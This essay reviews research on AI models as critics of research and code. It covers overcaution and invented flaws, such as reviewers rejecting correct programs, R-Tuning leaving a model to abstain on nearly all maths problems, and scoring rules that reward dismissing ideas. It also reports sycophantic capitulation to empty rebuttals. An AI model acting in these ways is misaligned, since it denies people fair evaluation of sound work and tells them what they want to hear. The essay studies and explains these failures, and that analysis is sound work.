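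The models gave less weight to people with an interest in the outcome. When the audited company's finance chief argued for management's figure, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never moved towards it. An author defending a paper also has an interest in the outcome, so recent models may resist an author's unsupported objection better than the older results suggest. But when the GPT-6 models and Opus did give way to someone, they almost always moved towards the more cautious estimate. If they behaved the same way as reviewers, which nobody seems to have tested, a hostile colleague could lower a paper's score more easily than its author could raise it.

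### Empty rebuttals to reviews of research papers

*When AI reviews science* does have models judge research. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 scored 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 from 0 to 10, with 25 from each of the conference's four decision categories. The models then received a confident rebuttal of their criticisms that contained no new evidence. In separate trials, the researchers reworded the papers' main claims. The table shows how the average score changed and includes each model's figures for the institutional prestige test described earlier.

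| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident rebuttal without evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |
| Prompt mentions a world-leading lab | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Prompt mentions a lesser-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Claims in cautious language | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Claims in bold language | −0.10 | −0.24 |

No score fell after the rebuttal, and 81% of papers scored higher according to the main text, though a caption gives 89%. The study calls this near-universal capitulation, which seems too strong. A rise of about half a point is a concession, and the study doesn't report how many recommendations it would have reversed. The study also had no control in which the models scored the papers again without a rebuttal, so some of the rise may come from rescoring alone. No paper received a valid rebuttal, so it isn't clear whether good evidence would have raised the scores further.

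According to the study, the models penalised caution but treated bold wording much like the original. That is roughly true of Gemini, but GPT 5.1 deducted nearly as many points for bold wording as for cautious wording. Someone who presents an unconventional idea cautiously could lose points with either model. If the effects are additive, a rebuttal without evidence would more than recover the points lost with GPT 5.1, but only for authors willing to make one.

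Research reviewing provides a little more evidence. *ReviewerToo* (2025), which also used ICLR papers, found that AI reviewers performed worse after a round of author rebuttals and suggests that they defer too much to authors. Human reviewers appear to be more selective. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that human reviewers' score changes were concentrated among borderline papers, and that clarifications backed by evidence raised scores more often than vague defences. But authors with good evidence may also have better papers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rebuttal.

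### How much of a reversal reflects the argument

A critic that withdraws an objection after a good rebuttal may have followed the argument, or it may withdraw objections whenever anyone complains. To tell the difference, researchers can compare two rates:

effect of argument = reversal rate after a valid rebuttal − reversal rate after an empty one

To judge whether a critic is open to correction, we need to know how often it reverses its mistaken verdicts after a valid rebuttal and how often it does so after an empty one. If it reverses 70% after a valid rebuttal and 60% after an empty one, only 10 percentage points are due to the argument. Three invented critics illustrate why both rates are needed.

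| Critic | Reverses after a valid rebuttal | Reverses after an empty rebuttal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| B | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| C | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

Critics A and C have the same difference, but A changes its judgment for almost any user who objects, while C does so for almost none. Only B responds mainly to the user's argument.

For a fair comparison, researchers should continue the conversation twice from the same mistaken verdict, once with a valid rebuttal and once with an empty one of similar length and tone. In the gluon case, the valid rebuttal would point out that the textbook argument assumes no special alignment, and the empty one would only insist that the critic had misunderstood. Researchers should also test how often the critic abandons correct objections in response to empty rebuttals.

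The nearest published figure comes from Kim and Khashabi, who measured how much more often models switched answers when the user was right than when the user was wrong. When the user said "The answer should be C", with no argument, the gap was about 17 points (92.9% versus 75.7%). The models were apparently less sure of their wrong answers and dropped them more readily. In the formal messages, adding full reasoning to the bare answer raised the overall rate of switching by 32 points, from 24.1% to 56.1%, but the gap between right and wrong users grew by only 6 points, from 15 to 21. Most of the increase in switching therefore applied to mistaken users too.

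An objection that gives no reasons can also be useful if it prompts the model to reconsider. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A model that changes its answer after such an objection is therefore not always giving in, and a test that cuts the model off early will miss many corrections.

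Whether such protests help overall depends on how often the first answer is right. If a is the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

This is positive when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with the longer limit, the threshold is 76%, and the model had answered 66% of the questions correctly.

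A critic of unconventional ideas could be on the other side of the threshold. Suppose it has dismissed 100 ideas, of which two are sound, and every author protests without offering an argument. If the critic changed its verdicts at the same rates as Qwen3-4B, it would approve about one sound idea and about 13 flawed ones. Its verdicts would be much worse overall, even though changing answers at those rates improved Qwen3-4B's exam answers.

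### Refusing to move when the author is right

A developer could prevent capitulation by training a critic never to change its mind, but the critic would then reject valid rebuttals too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training against capitulation has this effect, using four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and questions about facts and arithmetic. When a model's answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one without evidence. When the model was wrong, the researchers supplied a note supporting the correct answer.

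They then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this cut the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers by 32.9 points. But the training reduced the rate at which the model used evidence to correct wrong answers even more, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user presented it as a personal belief.

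Training against capitulation can make a model ignore good evidence, but it doesn't always. On questions about little-known people and works, the same training made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to give up right answers and about 10 points more likely to correct wrong ones. Adding examples of justified changes of mind to the training also helped. On the fact-checking dataset, the rate at which the model gave up right answers then fell by 26.4 points, and the model became no worse at using evidence. The combined training was less successful elsewhere, and with Qwen3-8B it failed to improve both behaviours together on three of the four datasets.

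Even before any training against capitulation, all four models corrected fewer wrong answers on average when the evidence came as the user's own claim than when it came as a reference note. Gemma-3-4B corrected 59.8% with a reference note and 44.7% with the same content after "I think". An author with a valid objection may therefore do better to quote a source, if there is one, than to explain the point in their own words.

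In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of users' correct answers. These users gave no evidence and said they weren't sure, so even a critic that changed its verdict only for good reasons would often reject their corrections. The study's own training method kept acceptance at 64.8% or higher while still making the models resistant to misleading users, so the two aims can be compatible.

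Cruder methods have more trouble stopping a model from abandoning right answers without also making it correct fewer wrong ones. In a test where Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, Lee stopped it from abandoning any right answers by altering its internal activity, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Instructing the model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

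The auditing experiment gives some reason to think that newer models can stand firm and still respond to evidence. Wang gave the models management's explanation for an unusual figure, either alone or with three supporting documents. GPT-6 Astra kept to the audit team's expected figure when it had only the explanation, but its average estimate moved 70% of the way towards management's when it also had the documents. It hardly responded to objections without evidence. However, the models saw the documents before making their first estimate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same evidence would change Astra's verdict after it had given one.

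## How training against confident errors can produce routine dismissal

Users may act on a model's confident false statements, so developers train models to avoid them. If the training penalizes a critic for endorsing bad ideas but never for dismissing good ones, the critic's safest policy may be to dismiss nearly everything.

Suppose a developer scores a critic's verdicts during training. Endorsing a sound idea earns 1 point, endorsing a flawed one costs k points, and dismissing an idea scores 0 whether or not the idea is sound. If the critic gives an idea a probability p of being sound, its expected score for endorsing is

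p − k × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if

p > k / (1 + k)

If k is 1, the critic should endorse ideas that are more than 50% likely to be sound. If k is 9, the threshold is 90%, and endorsing an idea with an 80% chance of being sound loses the critic 1 point on average. A critic that maximised its score would dismiss 100 such ideas, about 80 of them sound, and lose no points for doing so.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose the same rule for choosing between answering a question and saying "I don't know". They argue that models guess because most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. They would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9. (They give the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) In their proposal, the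 response that scores zero is "I don't know", which makes no claim about the answer, whereas "This idea is flawed" is a claim that can be false.

The developer could also score dismissals, giving 1 point for correctly calling an idea flawed and subtracting 9 for wrongly doing so. The critic could also answer "undecided" for 0 points. The table shows the expected scores when wrongly endorsing an idea also loses 9 points.

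| Chance that the idea is sound | Endorse | Call it flawed, dismissals unscored | Call it flawed, dismissals scored | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −8.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50% | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 80% | −1 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0 | −8.5 | 0 |

Once the developer also scores dismissals, the critic does best by endorsing ideas with more than a 90% chance of being right, calling ideas flawed when that chance is below 10%, and otherwise saying it is undecided. A wrong dismissal can now be penalized. But if an idea has only a 2% chance of being right, the critic still gains by calling it flawed without reading it. To prevent that, the developer would have to score the specific objection, so that "your third equation is wrong" earns a point only if the third equation is wrong.

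Applying a 90% threshold to every idea would do more harm to unconventional ones, because critics tend to be less sure of them. If a critic gives a sound conventional idea a 95% chance of being right and an equally sound unconventional idea 70%, it endorses only the conventional one. The critic would then be biased against unconventional ideas even if nobody had trained it on them. This prediction depends on an assumed scoring rule, and there is no public evidence that any developer scores criticism this way.

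### What the developers' guidelines ask for

The guidelines that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models' behaviour do not ask for routine dismissal. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model asked to critique someone's work should give constructive feedback and act as a firm sounding board rather than hand out praise. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to engage critically with speculative ideas and avoid empty validation. It also says that Claude's confidence should follow the evidence, even where that conflicts with the positions of official scientific bodies, and it treats excessive caution as a real problem.

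OpenAI's document comes closer to a scoring rule. It ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Telling a student that the gluon claim is definitely flawed would rank among the worst outcomes, unless the person or program grading the reply treated a dismissal as "no answer", which would put it in the middle. So training could still reward dismissal even if the guidelines are sensible, depending on how graders apply them.

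### Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-level reward on factual questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 1, which corresponds to k = 1. During training, the model answered each question several times, and the method made the answers that scored above the average for that question more likely.

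For comparison, the team trained a model with a two-level reward that deducted a point for both wrong answers and "I don't know". They then varied the score for "I don't know" in the three-level version. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents provided.

| Training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
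| "I don't know" scores the same as an error | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| "I don't know" scores −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| "I don't know" scores 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| "I don't know" scores +0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The neutral score cut wrong answers by more than half and also raised the share of correct ones. Rewarding the model for saying "I don't know" made it too cautious. Correct answers were 6.1 points lower than with the neutral score, while wrong answers were only 3.6 points lower.

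Another training method in the study, R-Tuning, had a much worse effect. It teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions that it failed in every one of many earlier attempts. After R-Tuning on factual questions, the model said "I don't know" to 91.3% of problems on a school mathematics test and solved 2.4%. Before R-Tuning, it had solved 83.0%. Ordinary training on the correct answers, with no "I don't know" examples, also cut the score to 16.3%, so learning to abstain did not cause all of the damage. But the R-Tuning result shows that a model trained to decline questions in one subject can go on to decline almost everything in another. The model trained with the neutral score solved 84.6% of the mathematics problems and abstained on 2.7%.

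A developer using this method to train a critic would need to decide what counts as abstaining. The closest equivalent to "I don't know" is "I found no error, but I couldn't check steps four and five". If the grader gave 0 points to both that reply and "this idea is flawed", training wouldn't favor the more accurate reply.

The developer would also need to know which ideas are sound. Wei and colleagues had a reference answer for every question, but research ideas don't have reference answers. If the grader relied on a textbook to judge the gluon claim, it would deduct a point from a critic that correctly endorsed the claim. The critic would then learn to agree with the textbook, even if the reward were perfectly balanced.

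### Critics that invent flaws

The clearest evidence of critics inventing flaws comes from computer programs, because tests can establish whether a program works. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) gave five models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the description. Each task came with one correct program and one with a bug. The prompt asked for only a yes or no, for an explanation as well, or for both an explanation and a fix for any program the model rejected. The table shows the share of correct programs that the models rejected on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks.

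| Model | Yes or no only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 120 correct programs instead of 43, and accepted no faulty ones instead of four. The 77 additional false rejections would be worthwhile only if accepting a faulty program did more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

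The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation and the fix, so GPT-4o can't have been misled by an explanation it had already written. Asking for an explanation and a fix seems to have made "no" more likely, perhaps because only a "no" gave the model something to fix. The faults it invented commonly involved requirements or extreme inputs that weren't in the task, or crashes that there was no reason to expect from the code. Some objections may have been fairer than the scoring allows, since a brief task description can leave it unclear which inputs a program must handle.

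The programs were ordinary solutions to ordinary tasks, so these results are evidence of general harshness but not of a particular bias against unconventional work. They also show the effect of a prompt rather than of training. They are still a reason for caution about the five-part critique prompt, because it asks for the first failing step, even though it lets the critic report finding none.

AI reviewers of scientific papers make similar mistakes, though less often. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Most of their errors came from not knowing a subfield's methods well enough, losing track of material in long papers, or exaggerating minor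 problems.

Exaggerating minor problems is consistent with a model being overcritical. Ignorance of a subfield's methods suggests a different problem, because a critic unfamiliar with its conventions may object to conventional work as readily as to unconventional work.

However, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met a combined standard for correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% of those from the best-rated human reviewers. The instructions limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged 8.8, so a human reviewer who had to pick the five strongest points might also have scored higher. Even so, an AI critic can invent more faults than a good human reviewer and still give more useful criticism overall.

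### How the reward changes a critic's errors

Training experiments have produced both overcritical and overcautious critics. In Xi, Huang and colleagues' *Critique-RL* (2025), one small model solved school mathematics problems, a second criticised its solutions, and the first revised them. The team tried several rewards for training the critic.

One reward gave the critic 1 point when a wrong solution became right, but only 0.2 when a right solution stayed right. The critic became aggressive. It helped the other model correct more wrong solutions but did little to stop that model from making right ones wrong. With two other rewards, based on whether the final solution was right or had improved, the critic mostly encouraged the other model to leave its solutions alone, so right ones survived but many errors did too. With each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind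 of solution, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

Xi, Huang and colleagues then trained the critic in two stages. The first stage rewarded it for correctly judging whether a solution was right or wrong. The second also rewarded it for helping to correct errors. This training improved its judgment of both right and wrong solutions. The experiment supports the argument that a one-sided reward can produce one-sided criticism, and that rewarding both kinds of correct verdict can fix this. But every problem had a known answer, and neither the aggressive critic nor the balanced one had to judge an idea that contradicted what it had learned.

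*ReCrit* (2026) applies similar reasoning to scientific problems. Its reward adds 1 point when criticism turns a wrong solution into a correct one, deducts 1 when a correct solution becomes wrong, and adds 0.6 when a correct solution stays correct. It deducts only 0.1 when a wrong solution stays wrong, because a larger penalty could teach the model to revise blindly. A developer could score research criticism the same way, with points for leaving a sound argument alone.

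### Overcorrection against flattery

Efforts to stop models from flattering users could also make them dismissive critics. In the experiments on capitulation, small models trained to resist pressure sometimes also ignored good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) looked for the same trade-off in more recent models.

The test paired multiple-choice questions with a claim that a particular answer was correct, made either by the user or by a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. On half of the questions, the model's original answer was wrong and the claim was right, so changing the answer was an improvement. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claimed answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from the trustworthy source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

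Opus looks much less prone to flattery, but it was also much harder to correct. If the 27% is an average over both halves of the questions, Opus accepted at most 54% of the source's correct claims, and reached 54% only if it rejected every false one. Sonnet accepted nearly everything. This difference doesn't prove that training against flattery made Opus harder to correct, since a model that is more confident in its answers will resist claims from anyone.

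The effect of instructions on a single model is better evidence. Shapira and colleagues added warnings against flattery that mentioned only the user. The models then followed both the user and the trustworthy source less, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the recent models). An author who tells a critic not to flatter may therefore make it less likely to accept a textbook passage that supports the author's argument.

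Much of what looks like flattery may be excessive reliance on whatever the prompt contains. The models followed a user's false claim about as often even when told that only a private grader would see the answer. If flattery were the main cause, they should have followed it less often. In smaller open models, removing a tiny set of internal weights that supported agreement with users also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

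Training can fail in other ways. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only to accept evidence, the rate at which it corrected wrong answers to arithmetic questions rose by 15.0 points, but the rate at which it gave up right answers under pressure also rose, by 11.7 points. Training Qwen3-8B to resist pressure made it give in more often on all four datasets, perhaps because it had rarely given in before. Lee found that resistance and correction were much easier to separate when a small model had enough space to finish its reasoning, so the trade-off between them may be weaker in models that reason at length.

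These experiments show models becoming harder to correct, but not that training against flattery makes them attack sound ideas. A critic that resists correction will keep endorsing a good idea if it endorsed it at first. To find out whether such training makes critics contrary, researchers would need to compare their first verdicts on sound and flawed ideas before and after the training.

### Training on experts' ratings of ideas

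Developers could instead train critics to match experts' judgments. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected ratings for this purpose. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that AI had generated from their papers. The 6,749 scientists who took part rated each hypothesis on its novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and on how willing they would be to adopt it.

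The team then trained Qwen3-14B, an open model of moderate size, on pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist. The model gave each hypothesis a score s, and the training was based on a standard formula for comparisons:

probability that the scientist rates A above B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A's score is 1 point higher than B's, the formula gives a 73% chance that the scientist preferred A. Training adjusted the scores to make the scientists' actual preferences more probable, with a larger target gap between scores when the ratings were further apart. The table shows how often each judge picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher.

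| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on general human preferences | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

Training clearly improved agreement with the experts, but it's less clear how poorly the untrained models understood the ideas. General-purpose judges such as o4-mini gave many hypotheses nearly identical ratings, and a tie presumably counted as a wrong choice, which would explain scores below 50%. The comparison also includes none of the strongest models of late 2026.

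Bao and colleagues report that their model exceeds the 61% rate at which human reviewers agree with one another. That rate comes from conference reviews in which two people judged the same paper. The trained model instead predicted how scientists would rate hypotheses derived from their own papers, which may be an easier or harder task.

Better agreement could disadvantage unconventional ideas. The scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, and they rated those hypotheses as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. The team estimated that willingness to adopt a hypothesis rose by 0.31 for each point of probability, 0.13 for each point of feasibility and 0.12 for each point of novelty. Suppose two hypotheses are equally feasible, but one is 3 points more novel and 2 points less probable. Its novelty adds 0.36 and its lower probability subtracts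 0.62, so scientists would tend to prefer the more probable hypothesis.

This preference may not be a conservatism bias. Novelty still counted in an idea's favour, and scientists have good reason to prefer hypotheses that are more likely to be true. They may also be right to rate ideas close to their own as more probable, because they have already gathered evidence for them. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so we can't tell from the study whether the preference reflects sound judgment or attachment to familiar ideas.

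A model trained on the ratings would learn both, and its agreement score would improve while it acquired the experts' biases. Bao and colleagues trained their model to predict novelty, feasibility and probability, but not willingness to adopt, which leaves users free to give novelty more weight. But changing the weights wouldn't help if the probability ratings themselves are too low for unfamiliar ideas. Correcting that would require training on ideas that later experiments or proofs have settled, including some that the experts had rated improbable.
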